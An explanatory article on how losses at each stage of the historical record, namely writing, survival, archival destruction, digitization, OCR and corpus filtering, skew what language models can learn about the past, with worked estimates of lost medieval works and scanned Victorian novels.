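# How the Surviving and Digitized Record Shapes What Language Models Know About History

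## How a past event reaches a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about the Peloponnesian War or the harvests of the 1840s from text, without anyone entering the facts by hand. The text available is a small and uneven remainder of what people in the past did, said and wrote. Most events left no written trace, and many of the documents that people did write have since burned, rotted or been pulped. Libraries have scanned only part of what remains, software misreads some of the scans, and the companies and institutes that build models discard much of the text they collect. These losses are greater for some periods, places and people than for others, which affects what a model can know about each.

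### Learning facts by predicting words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define pretraining as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. This text is called the pretraining corpus. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

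A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. One of the textbook's examples is a sentence that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model can predict the continuation well only if its parameters somehow link the title to Virginia Woolf. A user can later retrieve facts through the same kind of prediction. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then does the same for "Darwin" after "Charles". Models can learn patterns this way whether or not they are true or fair. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the corpus keeps pairing "professor" with "he", the model may learn that too.

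*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression, because a model's parameters cannot hold everything, and the mix of the data helps determine what the model retains. The paper also distinguishes memorizing a sentence about Paris from knowing that Paris is the capital of France. A model that knows the fact can use it however it is worded, which requires training on varied wordings. Models are worse at learning facts that the corpus seldom mentions. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of each person, place and thing. The models correctly answered 7.4 percent of a set of factual questions, but 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text.

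Typical training corpora run from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and most of that text comes from the web. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Companies rarely publish the detailed make-up of their corpora, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so the best evidence comes from the few developers who do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one such open model, lists six sources for a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1 percent and academic PDFs 13.6 percent. Code, mathematical pages and scientific papers make up nearly all the rest, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 percent. None of the six is a collection of scanned historical books or newspapers, so a page from the 1850s could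 get in only if its text was already on the web or in a PDF that the developers' crawler found.

### The chain of selection

Several things all have to happen before a language model can learn about a strike at a small cotton mill in 1853 from an account written at the time. Someone has to write about the strike, perhaps a reporter on the local weekly. A copy of that issue has to survive. A library or a company has to photograph the page, which creates a digital surrogate, a stand-in for the physical document. Optical character recognition (OCR) software has to turn the image into readable text. Finally, whoever builds the corpus has to collect that text and keep it.

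*Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) compares digitized newspaper collections to Russian dolls, with the researcher's sample inside several layers that separate it from past society. Its example is the British Newspaper Archive, which holds more than 92 million pages but covers less than 20 percent of the newspapers at the British Library. Scanning the rest would still leave a skewed record of that society, because each newspaper reflected the interests of its owners, editors and advertisers before any library collected it.

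The last and newest step is choosing the training data. Archivists use the word "appraisal" for judging whether a document is worth preserving, and Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) argue in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that corpus builders make similar judgments, mostly with automatic filters and mainly to improve a model's performance on later tasks. The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion after filtering and removing repeats. They also left small sources out of pretraining, even valuable ones, because they thought these had too few tokens to make a difference at that scale and were better suited to a later stage of training. That is a sensible engineering rule, but it works against historical collections, many of which are small.

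The whole chain can be written as a product:

text in the corpus = words written × share surviving × share digitized × share usably transcribed × share kept

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step. The numbers in the following example are invented to show the arithmetic. The 2010s get a full score for digitization and transcription, assuming their text was digital from the start. They get a low score for the share kept because so much of the web is spam or repetition.

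| | 1850s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Words written (units) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share surviving | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Share digitized | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share usably transcribed | 0.7 | 1 |
| Share kept | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Text in the corpus (units) | 3.5 | 1,800 |

On these figures, people in the 2010s wrote 100 times as much as people in the 1850s, but the corpus holds about 514 times as much of their text. The ratio is higher in the corpus because 18 percent of the words written in the 2010s reach it, compared with 3.5 percent of those from the 1850s, which multiplies the original ratio by a little over five. Growth in writing accounts for much more of the imbalance than this difference in selection does. A corpus that sampled both decades at the same rate would still hold 100 words from the 2010s for every word from the 1850s.

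Because the steps multiply, we can compare how much each one contributes to the gap. In this example digitization contributes the most, favoring the 2010s by a factor of five. Survival adds a factor of 1.2 and transcription about 1.4, while the corpus builder's filter favors the 1850s, with a factor of 0.6. If libraries scanned every surviving page from the 1850s and nothing else changed, the decade's total would rise from 3.5 units to 17.5 and the ratio would fall to about 103 to 1. The half of the decade's writing that did not survive would still be missing. With real figures a different step might matter most, and for most periods one surely does, because estimates of loss differ enormously between, say, printed books and private letters.

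Each share in the table is an average over very different kinds of document. Suppose that half of the 1850s' 100 units were print and half were handwriting, and that 3.4 of the 3.5 units in the corpus came from print. Handwriting would then make up half of what people wrote but only about 3 percent of the corpus, and the decade's total would not show the difference.

### Survivorship bias and archival silence

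Survivorship bias is the error of treating what survived as a fair sample of what once existed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the first description to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied battle damage to aircraft in 1943. Only the planes that had flown home could be inspected, so their holes showed where a plane could take a hit and keep flying. The idea is much older. In *Cosmos of the Ancients*, Stenudd retells Cicero's story about Diagoras, a Greek who doubted the gods. A friend pointed to the many pictures of people saved from storms at sea by their vows to the gods. Diagoras answered that there were no pictures of those who had drowned.

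An archival silence is a gap in the record that exists because nobody recorded something, nobody kept the record, or nobody made it findable. The Society of American Archivists also includes distorted documentation in its definition, and allows for both accident and intent. Its dictionary links the idea to the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, who argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to tell a story, and decide in retrospect what was significant. For Trouillot, silences with different origins need different remedies. For example, scanning more documents does not supply accounts from people who never had the chance to write.

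In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, the social psychologist Michael Varnum observed that for most of human history nobody could read or write. Even after writing was invented, few people learned it, and fewer still left texts that survive, so the record overrepresents the educated and the elite. Varnum, who has proposed that psychologists use models of past writing to simulate past minds, called this bias a "really vexing challenge" for the proposal.

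A silence in the record leads to survivorship bias when someone reasons from the record without allowing for what is missing. A historian who knows that farm laborers left few letters can make that allowance. Ordinary pretraining doesn't, because the training score depends only on the tokens in the corpus. A model may still be able to generate a statement that most Greek tragedies are lost, but only because the corpus includes later scholars' writing about the loss.

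### When a text was written and what it is about

That example depends on the distinction between a text's writing date, when its author wrote it, and its subject date, the period it is about. The two dates coincide for the weekly's report on the mill strike, but they are more than 160 years apart for a 2015 textbook chapter on the strike. Older books can have this gap too. Livy described the founding of Rome about seven centuries after its traditional date, and an English-language corpus will mostly contain his work in much later translations.

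The selection chain counts text by when it was written. Counting by the period the text is about can give very different totals. To continue with invented numbers, suppose 1 percent of the corpus's text from the 2010s is about the 1850s. That is 18 units, about five times the 3.5 units that survive from the 1850s. A model trained on this corpus would learn about that decade mostly from people who never lived in it. This is probably even more true of Rome, because there are few ancient texts and a great many modern books and web pages about the Romans.

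*Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) offers indirect evidence of how much of a period comes through in later writing about it. The paper describes models that guessed a period from words alone. For Wikipedia biographies, they guessed the period the text was about, and names gave most of the evidence. For fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free e-books, they guessed when the text was written, and general vocabulary mattered more. The models that succeeded in dating the fiction were trained on Wikipedia biographies, all less than about ten years old. Recent writing about a period therefore evidently carries some of the vocabulary that marks the period's own writing. Whether it also carries the period's opinions is a harder question that can't be answered by dating novels.

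### Three faults

A corpus can cover a period poorly in three ways: it can contain too little text on the period, an unrepresentative sample of the period's writing, or later views that are mistaken for the period's own. People often call all three "bias", but fixing one may not fix another.

The simplest problem is too little text, partly in proportion to the rest of the training data. The British Newspaper Archive contains about 150 billion words, but at a little over one token per word, it would make up only roughly 3 percent of the Olmo 3 corpus. Adding more text from or about the period does help with this problem.

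Adding more text does not make a sample more representative if the new text comes from the same kind of source. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on old text rather than the modern web, but 97.68 percent of its corpus comes from a single collection of books from Harvard's library, weighted toward American publications. The corpus has no historical records from English-speaking regions beyond the United States and Britain. In their work on newspapers, Beelen and colleagues first measure how much is missing and then, as a separate problem, which voices the gaps leave over- or under-represented.

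*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a set of test questions that models must answer as a writer from a specified historical setting would. One question concerns how much Western education in India owed to the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay. A government commission's report of 1882 treated Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had led the way, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A model trained on many official reports but few books like Basu's could learn a lopsided account of the subject, even if its corpus held plenty of text about it.

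Some researchers think unrepresentative writing explains faults that models from different companies share. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models misrepresent the world's writing systems in the same way, and attributes this to five centuries of unequal power over who could write about whom. Outsiders who catalogued minority scripts left far more descriptions of them than the scripts' own users did. The explanation is plausible, but the agreement among the four models is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because most developers draw on Common Crawl and many filter it in similar ways. The shared error could have come from how the training corpora were built as well as from the historical record.

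A model may present later views as a period's own. This fault is the hardest to spot, because the answer may be fluent and contain many correct facts. Underwood and colleagues worry about students who ask a model what "Victorians thought" about some social problem and have no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) warns that most current models also risk reading present-day meanings into individual words in earlier texts. In the 1850s, for example, a "computer" was a person who did sums. Adding modern books about a period to a model's training data would give it more facts but could easily make this fault worse.

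*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) provides direct evidence that a model's style can remain modern even when it continues period prose. Researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used a second model to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates clustered in the twenty-first century, the source of most of GPT-4o's training data, and showing it twenty examples of period prose instead of one did not help. For a much more limited model trained only on text from 1880 to 1914, the estimates clustered in the early twentieth century, as they did for the real passages. The test measured only style, so it doesn't show how modern the ideas in GPT-4o's continuations were.

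## What was recorded and what survived

### Who got written down

People mostly write down what they have a use for. The owner of the mill where workers struck in 1853 would have kept a wage book, which would show who was missing on a given day but not why. Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, pointed out that absence from work does not by itself make a strike, since workers could also have agreed to stay home if it snowed. They are on strike only if they think they are, so an account of a strike must include their reasons, in their own words or at least in paraphrase. An archive can hold those reasons only if a striker or a reporter wrote them down.

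For the mill strike, Trouillot's four moments of silence would look like this:

- Fact creation, the making of sources: a reporter writes about the strike or leaves it out.
- Fact assembly, the making of archives: a library keeps the newspaper, while the strikers' families throw out their letters.
- Fact retrieval, the making of narratives: a historian of the cotton trade finds the report and decides whether to mention it.
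- Retrospective significance, the making of "history in the final instance": later generations decide, in textbooks and anniversaries, whether such strikes mattered.

Trouillot warned against reading the list as a chronological sequence, because the moments overlap and influence one another. The book's main example is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in a French colony overthrew their masters and founded a state. Trouillot argued that the revolution was unthinkable to Western observers even while it was happening, so it already appears insignificant in the sources. The chapter on that silence contains no new facts. Another chapter is about a former slave who became a colonel in the revolution and whom historians forgot. The evidence about him was already in known documents, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it into a story.

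The two cases need different additions to a training corpus. One good modern chapter about the colonel would probably improve a model's knowledge of that case a lot, because the corpus lacked a narrative. Adding more French documents from the 1790s would improve its knowledge of the revolution as a whole much less, and might make it worse, because their writers shared the blind spot.

### What archives destroy

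Most losses of government records are planned. In the United States, each federal agency lists the kinds of records it holds and drafts a schedule that sets how long to keep each kind and whether to destroy it afterwards or send it to the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). NARA archivists appraise the records, the public can comment on plans to destroy them, and the head of NARA must approve every schedule. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020) puts the share of created records that are kept permanently at around 3 percent, and NARA's *About the National Archives* puts it at 1 to 3 percent.

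In Britain, The National Archives says that around 5 percent of government records are kept. Rock (2016), in *A Brief History of Record Management at the National Archives*, wrote that some 98 percent of government files had gone, and that officials put a firm emphasis on destruction from the 1950s, partly because they were short of shelf space. A minister told Parliament that the share destroyed could not be calculated precisely because departments did not have to report how many records they created (Hansard, 2002). In a written answer, one department reported selecting 402 feet of records in 1996 and destroying 2,743 feet, about 87 percent of the total (Hansard, 1997). It called that rate of destruction unusually high, although it is well below the 95 percent implied by The National Archives' figure. The department usually selected files when they were 27 years old, so its figures presumably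 leave out whatever it had destroyed earlier.

The share of history lost is probably smaller than the 97 percent of paper lost, because many records cover matters such as ordering supplies. NARA considers the overwhelming majority of government information to have little value as evidence. In 2018, it still held the equivalent of 12.5 billion pages in traditional formats. If a page averages 300 words, which is a guess, that is 3.75 trillion words, more than half the number of tokens in the whole Olmo 3 corpus. For recent official records, incomplete scanning probably limits what language models can learn more than destruction does.

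Appraisal affects which kinds of official records survive to be scanned. NARA's criteria favor records of citizens' rights, major policy, foreign relations and significant effects on people and places. A clerk's routine files are much less likely to qualify, even though a historian of office work might want them.

Officials have also destroyed records because of what was in them. As British colonies approached independence, their administrations had to decide which papers to burn, which to leave and which to ship to London. The catalogue entry for the shipped files, The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, summarizes a Colonial Office telegram of 3 May 1961 that set the general rule. New governments were not to receive papers that might embarrass the British government or its police, soldiers and informers, that might expose intelligence sources, or that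 their ministers might use "unethically".

Hurst (2025), in *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past*, describes how officials across the empire destroyed or removed records in a project that became known as Operation Legacy. Officials incinerated records in Malaya, threw Ugandan ones into Lake Victoria and dumped papers from Sarawak in the South China Sea. In North Borneo they checked correspondence for content to remove before handing over the files. Many administrations let only white officials see or sort certain records. About 20,000 files from some 40 colonies reached Britain, where the government repeatedly denied having them. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office said it recognized the collection's significance in 2011 only because of searches for a court case that Kenyan veterans of the Mau Mau uprising had brought. Hurst writes that most of the records from these colonies were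 destroyed, and that no one can say how many there were.

The 1961 rule made embarrassment a reason to destroy a record, whereas scheduled destruction is supposed to disregard whom a record embarrasses. The files left behind in the former colonies therefore make British rule look better than the original files would have, and copying more of them into a corpus would reproduce that bias. Hong Kong was an exception. Hurst found no evidence of mass destruction there, and about 88,000 of its files, mostly copies, went to Britain. Those files survive, but they are still closed to the public.

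### Estimating how many works are missing

The surviving colonial files include some records of what officials destroyed, but no such records exist for medieval stories. Historians have traditionally estimated losses by checking how many of the books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist. For the Holy Roman Empire, this method gives survival rates of about 7 percent for ordinary manuscripts and 20 percent for expensive ones. But the catalogues come from places that looked after their books, and the cataloguers often left out the cheap ones.

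In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) used a method from ecology to estimate how many medieval works have been lost. Ecologists surveying a forest never see every species, but the number of species they see only once or twice helps them estimate how many they missed. The researchers treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. A work here means a story that scholars list as a single item, such as one romance about King Arthur, even if its wording varies between copies. The researchers also counted fragments, including strips of parchment that later bookbinders had used to strengthen spines, and regarded a work as lost if no copy is known to survive.

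Their data cover heroic and chivalric fiction in six languages, with 799 works in 3,648 surviving manuscripts. To estimate the number of missing works, they used a formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, one of the paper's authors:

unseen works ≈ f1² / (2 × f2)

Here f1 is the number of works that survive in exactly one copy, and f2 is the number that survive in exactly two. The full version multiplies the result by a number very close to one. An invented example shows why these two counts are enough in a simple case. Suppose 1,000 works were written and chance left an average of one surviving copy of each. Under a Poisson distribution, which describes rare random events, about 368 works would have no copies left, 368 would have one and 184 would have two. A researcher could observe only the last two numbers. Squaring the 368 works with one copy and dividing by twice 184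 gives 368, the number of lost works.

For the six literatures together, f1 is 326 and f2 is 143. Dividing the square of 326 (106,276) by twice 143 (286) gives about 372 missing works. Adding the 799 survivors makes about 1,170 originals, of which 68 percent survive. The table's estimates of the originals in each language apply the same formula to the counts that Kestemont and colleagues published.

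| Literature | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Estimated original works | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 152 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 179 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 415 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 162 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 151 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
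| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 232 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 1,170 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

The six separate estimates add up to about 1,290 works, more than the 1,170 in the bottom row, because the formula gives a lower answer when it pools literatures with different histories. Going by the separate estimates, about 62 percent of works survive.

The figure for manuscripts needs a further step. The researchers asked how many more manuscripts someone would have to find, at the same odds as before, until every missing work had turned up at least once. The answer is a multiple x of the number already known, where x solves

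2 × f1 × (1 + x) = e^(2 × f2 × x / f1)

Across all six literatures, about 10.1 manuscripts are missing for each one that survives, which means some 37,000 are missing from an original total of about 40,600. The resulting survival rate of 9 percent is close to the 7 percent from library catalogues, which is reassuring because the two methods use different evidence.

Works survive at a much higher rate than manuscripts because one copy is enough to save a work. One copy is also enough to get a work into a language model's training corpus, if somebody edits it and puts the text online. The 68 percent survival rate for works is therefore the better guide to how much of this fiction a corpus could ever contain. However, some works counted as missing can still be read. Kestemont and colleagues left out medieval works known only from later copies, using a cut-off of 1600 for Irish. That excluded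 *Buile Shuibhne*, the tale of a king who goes mad in battle, although its text survives.

### Why Irish stories fared better than English ones

An estimated 81 percent of Irish works survive but only 39 percent of English ones, even though the average surviving work exists in a similar number of manuscripts, 2.4 for Irish and 2.6 for English. The estimates differ because the copies are distributed differently. In English, 61 percent of surviving works exist in a single copy and 12 percent in two, compared with 37 and 29 percent in Irish. A few English works have a disproportionate share of the copies. *The Tale of Gamelyn*, for example, survives in unusually many manuscripts because scribes copied it along with Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*.

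Ecologists call an equal spread of individuals across species "evenness". In a literature, an even spread of manuscripts across works helps more works survive. If two literatures each have ten works and 100 manuscripts, and 90 percent of the manuscripts perish at random, the more even one will probably keep more works. With ten copies of every work, each work has a 65 percent chance of keeping at least one, so six or seven works survive on average. With 91 copies of one work and one copy of each of the other nine, the popular work will almost certainly survive, but only about one of the others will, leaving about two works. French literature was uneven. It has 1,473 surviving manuscripts, more than any of the other literatures, but Kestemont and colleagues estimate that almost half its works are lost because so many existed in few copies.

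Evenness can't fully explain why the Irish tales survived. Irish manuscripts survived at about four times the English rate, which would have helped however they were distributed. The researchers also calculated evenness from the same counts they used to estimate survival, so it isn't separate evidence of what protected the tales. They suggest a parallel with islands, where ecologists find more even populations. The parallel fits Ireland and Iceland well but not Britain, which is also an island, since English has the lowest survival rate of the six languages.

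The English survival rate is low partly because the literature was sorted by language. After the Norman Conquest, much of England's elite read French, and many English romances adapt earlier ones in Anglo-Norman, the French of England. When Kestemont and colleagues added the Anglo-Norman works, the survival rate rose from 38.6 to 51.6 percent. The estimates also have wide 95 percent intervals, 23 to 57 percent for English alone and 70 to 91 percent for Irish. These are far enough apart to conclude that Irish fared better than English, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank Irish above German or Icelandic.

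### Why the true losses may be larger

Chao1 estimates the minimum number of missing works, so 68 percent is best read as an upper limit on survival. The formula was exactly right in the simple example above because every work had the same chance of survival, but when the chances differ, its estimate is too low. Suppose that half of 1,000 works were popular and left an average of two copies each, while the other half were obscure and left an average of a tenth of a copy. About 520 works would disappear, most of them obscure. About 181 works would survive in one copy and 138 in two, and from those counts the formula would estimate only about 119 missing works. A researcher would conclude that 80 percent of the works had survived, when only 48 percent had.

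Kestemont and colleagues note that the estimate is nearly unbiased if the lost works and the single-copy works had similar chances of survival on average. This is hard to check because nobody can examine the lost works. The researchers tried three other formulas, which mostly gave lower survival rates. For French, the estimates ranged from 37 to 54 percent, with Chao1 giving the highest.

*The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025) shows how low the minimum can be. It applies Chao1 to a catalogue of musical sources from nearly 3,000 libraries and other institutions, counting composers as species. The full catalogue names 48,524 composers, and the formula gives a total of at least 78,432, so at most 62 percent are on record. When only the ten largest institutions are included, the estimate falls to 32,989, about 15,500 fewer composers than the full catalogue already names. The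 big libraries hold a different selection of composers from the small ones, and the formula can't account for a kind of material that barely appears in its sample. Estimates of what is missing from history are likely to have the same problem if they use only the great national libraries.

"Missing" in these estimates covers works that have perished and works that survive but haven't been catalogued. Medieval fragments still turn up in the bindings of later books. A model could learn from an uncatalogued manuscript after someone finds it, but the formula can't be used to estimate how many of the 372 missing works still survive.

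### Copying and loss over five centuries

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that the ecological method ignores time. It counts a manuscript from 1200 and one from 1450 as equivalent sightings, although scribes were making new copies while others were being lost. They instead use a birth-and-death model, a kind of simulation that biologists use for populations. Each work starts as a single manuscript. In every three-month step, each manuscript has a small probability λ of being copied and a small probability μ of being lost. This goes on for 250 years, roughly from the rise of French romances to the arrival of printing. Copying then stops, and for another 250 years manuscripts can only disappear.

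The researchers simulated 10,000 works for each of many pairs of copying and loss rates and looked for the pairs whose results resembled real French chivalric literature. They compared the number of surviving copies per work, the years between the oldest and youngest of those copies, and the family trees that scholars reconstruct from errors the manuscripts share. The best matches had copying rates of 0.0075 to 0.0095 and loss rates of 0.0032 to 0.0044 per step. At those rates, scribes copied the average manuscript about twice, and half of all manuscripts were lost within 40 to 60 years.

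The expected share of manuscripts that survive has an exact formula. With a steps of copying followed by b steps of loss alone, it is

e^((λ − μ)a − μb) / [1 + (λ / (λ − μ)) × (e^((λ − μ)a) − 1)]

The top line is the average number of copies left at the end, and the bottom line is the average number ever made. In the middle of the best-fitting range, λ is 0.0085, μ is 0.0038, and a and b are both 1,000. With these values, a work produces an average of 198 manuscripts over the 250 years of copying, of which 110 still exist when copying stops. After another 250 years, about 2.5 remain, or 1.2 percent of the 198.

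At the same rates, about 45 percent of works survive. About 44 percent are lost before copying stops, and only another 10 percent or so disappear in the long decline that follows. A new work is most at risk at the start, because its only manuscript has a 31 percent chance of perishing before anyone copies it. Fires and wars in later centuries destroyed most of the manuscripts, but in this model most of the lost works had already disappeared by then, usually within a few decades of being written. Which works survived therefore depended largely on medieval readers and luck.

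Across the best-fitting range, Camps and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 percent of French chivalric works and about 1 percent of their manuscripts survive. Kestemont and colleagues estimated 53.5 percent of works and 5.4 percent of manuscripts for French, so the two methods roughly agree on works but differ by a factor of about five on manuscripts. When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their simulated works, for which they knew the true survival rate, it overstated survival by a factor of two.

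That last test is less damaging to Chao1 than it looks, because the simulated literature differs from the real one. The simulation doesn't reproduce the few works that survive in very large numbers of copies. Its family trees are also more balanced than real ones, and it leaves out disruptions to copying such as the Black Death and the Hundred Years' War. Camps and colleagues acknowledge these differences, and suggest that letting new texts arise from old ones, as romances often did, might remove some of them. Their agreement with historians about manuscripts isn't fully independent, because they used earlier loss estimates to decide which range of rates to search. A fair reading of both studies is that roughly half of French chivalric works survive, perhaps somewhat fewer, along with a low single-digit percentage of the manuscripts.

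Survival rates for different kinds of text vary widely around that average. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022), which used an earlier version of the model, estimated that only 22 percent of the older French epics about Charlemagne and his knights survive, while the rate for romances was closer to the general estimate. The loss rates that Camps and colleagues collected for other kinds of document vary just as much. For early books printed in Venice, they range from 73 percent for a collection of church law on parchment to 99.3 percent for popular tales of chivalry. Only 41 percent of the books in a 1487 catalogue of the dukes of Burgundy's luxury library are lost. About 90 percent of the original documents listed in the registers of Louis X of France are lost, and the figure for judgments of the king's court is 99 percent. Almost nothing remains of the books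 the Maya wrote before the Spanish conquest.

Price, material and ownership explain much of this pattern. An expensive parchment volume in a monastery or a palace was much more likely to survive than a cheap book that people read for fun. A corpus that contained every surviving medieval text would still have too much law and religion, too little entertainment, and far more from institutions than from households.

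Surviving works also don't always keep the form their authors gave them. In the simulations that best fit the French data, the latest common ancestor of the surviving copies was typically two generations of copying below the original. Scholars who compare those copies can usually reconstruct only that ancestor, including any changes scribes had already made.

Both methods estimate how many works are missing, but neither recovers any of their text. The Old English poem *Waldere* survives in two short fragments of one manuscript. Scholars think the whole poem probably ran to more than a thousand lines, based on related stories and the level of detail in the fragments. Most of those lines are lost. A language model could generate plausible replacements, but only from patterns in the surviving poems, which are the source of the survivorship bias. A corpus builder can give the fragments more weight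 in training, but that doesn't supply the rest of the poem.

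## Which surviving records were digitized

Libraries and archives have mostly chosen what to scan based on cost, copyright, and what paying partners wanted, and few have chosen with the aim of representing the past fairly.

### Books scanned by the shelf

Google began scanning library books in bulk in 2004 and went on to scan more than 30 million volumes. Its early partners included Harvard, Oxford and the New York Public Library. Another group of libraries, the Open Content Alliance, started in 2005 and hired the Internet Archive, a nonprofit, to do the scanning. Microsoft provided significant funding until 2008. According to *What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (Riddell and Bassett, 2019), bulk programs generally picked whole shelves or floors rather than individual books.

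Scanning whole shelves stopped anyone from favoring one title over its neighbor, but the scanned shelves weren't a random sample of the library. Programs tended to skip special collections, where libraries keep their rare books. The equipment couldn't handle very large or very small items, so large atlases often weren't scanned.

Scanning whole shelves also reproduces the choices of the people who stocked them. British law required publishers to deposit copies of new books with certain libraries, including Oxford and the British Library, so those two should hold nearly every novel from the period. An American library had a London first edition only if someone had thought the book worth shipping across the Atlantic.

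### Which novels of the 1830s are online

Riddell and Bassett asked whether the scanned books resemble the books that publishers issued. They took all 94 novels first published in the British Isles in 1838 and a random sample of 32 of the 90 from 1836. They searched for each in Google Books, the Internet Archive, the British Library's collection and HathiTrust, a consortium that pools its members' scans. They counted a novel only if they could find every volume of a first edition. They found 106 of the 126, or 84 percent.

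| Author and format | Novels published | Scanned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, single volume | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Woman, multivolume | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Man, single volume | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Man, multivolume | 44 | 42 | 95% |
| Gender unknown, single volume | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Gender unknown, multivolume | 3 | 3 | 100% |

At the time, novels in two or three volumes had more prestige than novels in one, so libraries may have been keener to collect them. Of the multivolume novels, 94 percent are online, compared with 72 percent of the single-volume ones. The rates are 92 percent for novels by men and 78 percent for novels by women. Format explains part of this difference, because 56 percent of the women's novels were single volumes, compared with 31 percent of the men's. If women had published in the same mix of formats as men, and the scanning rate for each format had stayed the same,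 about 84 percent of their novels would be online, still eight or nine points below the rate for men.

Some of the groups are tiny, and three scans out of three novels is poor evidence that every such novel is online. Riddell and Bassett therefore used a hierarchical model, which draws on data from all the groups to estimate the probability that a novel in each group was scanned. It treats the number of scanned novels in a group as a binomial draw, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. It assumes that the six probabilities come from one shared distribution, whose shape it estimates from the data.

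Here, the results are almost the same as if each group had four extra novels, three of them scanned. The estimated share scanned becomes 6 out of 7 (86 percent) for the group of three novels, 22 out of 32 (69 percent) for single-volume novels by women, and 45 out of 48 (94 percent) for multivolume novels by men. Under the model, there is a 99 percent probability that the true rate is higher for the men's multivolume novels than for the women's single volumes.

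Digital libraries underrepresent novels by women, but not by much. Riddell and Bassett calculate that 200 novels drawn from these libraries would include about 74 by women, when a fair sample would have 79. Single-volume novels by women would lose the most, with 37 instead of 44. The loss to a language model is probably smaller still, because a model could learn the same story from a later edition, and Riddell and Bassett didn't count later editions.

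The British Library had scanned only 36 percent of the novels that Riddell and Bassett checked there, and none of the 37 multivolume novels from 1836. The odds of that happening by chance were about 1 in 13,000, and Riddell and Bassett had no explanation for it. Among single-volume novels, the library's scanning rate didn't vary noticeably by the author's gender, so the disadvantage to women's novels probably arose when other libraries decided what to collect.

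Yet nearly all the multivolume novels are online somewhere, because another library scanned its copy. Copies in other libraries protect printed books, but not unpublished records, from a gap in one library's scanning program, just as a medieval romance was safer in many manuscripts than in one.

### Counting what is missing

Riddell and Bassett could calculate a percentage only because bibliographers had listed every known novel from those two years, whether or not anyone had scanned it. Scholars estimating the loss of medieval romances had no such list, so they had to infer the number of missing works from the survivors.

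A library catalogue is a weaker substitute. Riddell and Bassett describe an earlier study by Jones, who drew 398 titles from the Boston Athenæum's nineteenth-century library catalogue and found 59 percent of them in Google Books. That figure excludes books the Athenæum never owned. Comparing two digital collections wouldn't reveal cheap novels missing from both. Even the best lists have gaps, and a handful of novels from 1800 to 1829 turned up after bibliographers had published what they thought was a full list for those years.

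For British newspapers, a list survives from the period. Charles Mitchell, a London publisher, issued a *Newspaper Press Directory* in 1846, and it appeared every year from 1856. Advertisers used it to decide where to buy space, so its entries gave each paper's price, place of publication and declared politics. Beelen and colleagues turned the directories into a dataset and linked it to about 1,600 digitized titles in the British Newspaper Archive, dating from 1780 to 1920. This gave them details such as price and politics that a modern list of titles would not include.

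By one estimate, about 20 percent of the newspaper titles had been digitized by 2021. More titles have been digitized from the second half of the nineteenth century than from the first, but the share falls almost continuously from about 1860 because the number of titles published grew faster than the number digitized. In an invented example, 200 scanned titles out of 1,000 is 20 percent, while 250 out of 2,000 is 12.5 percent. A corpus builder who looked only at the scans would think coverage was improving. The share is also lower for London papers than for provincial ones.

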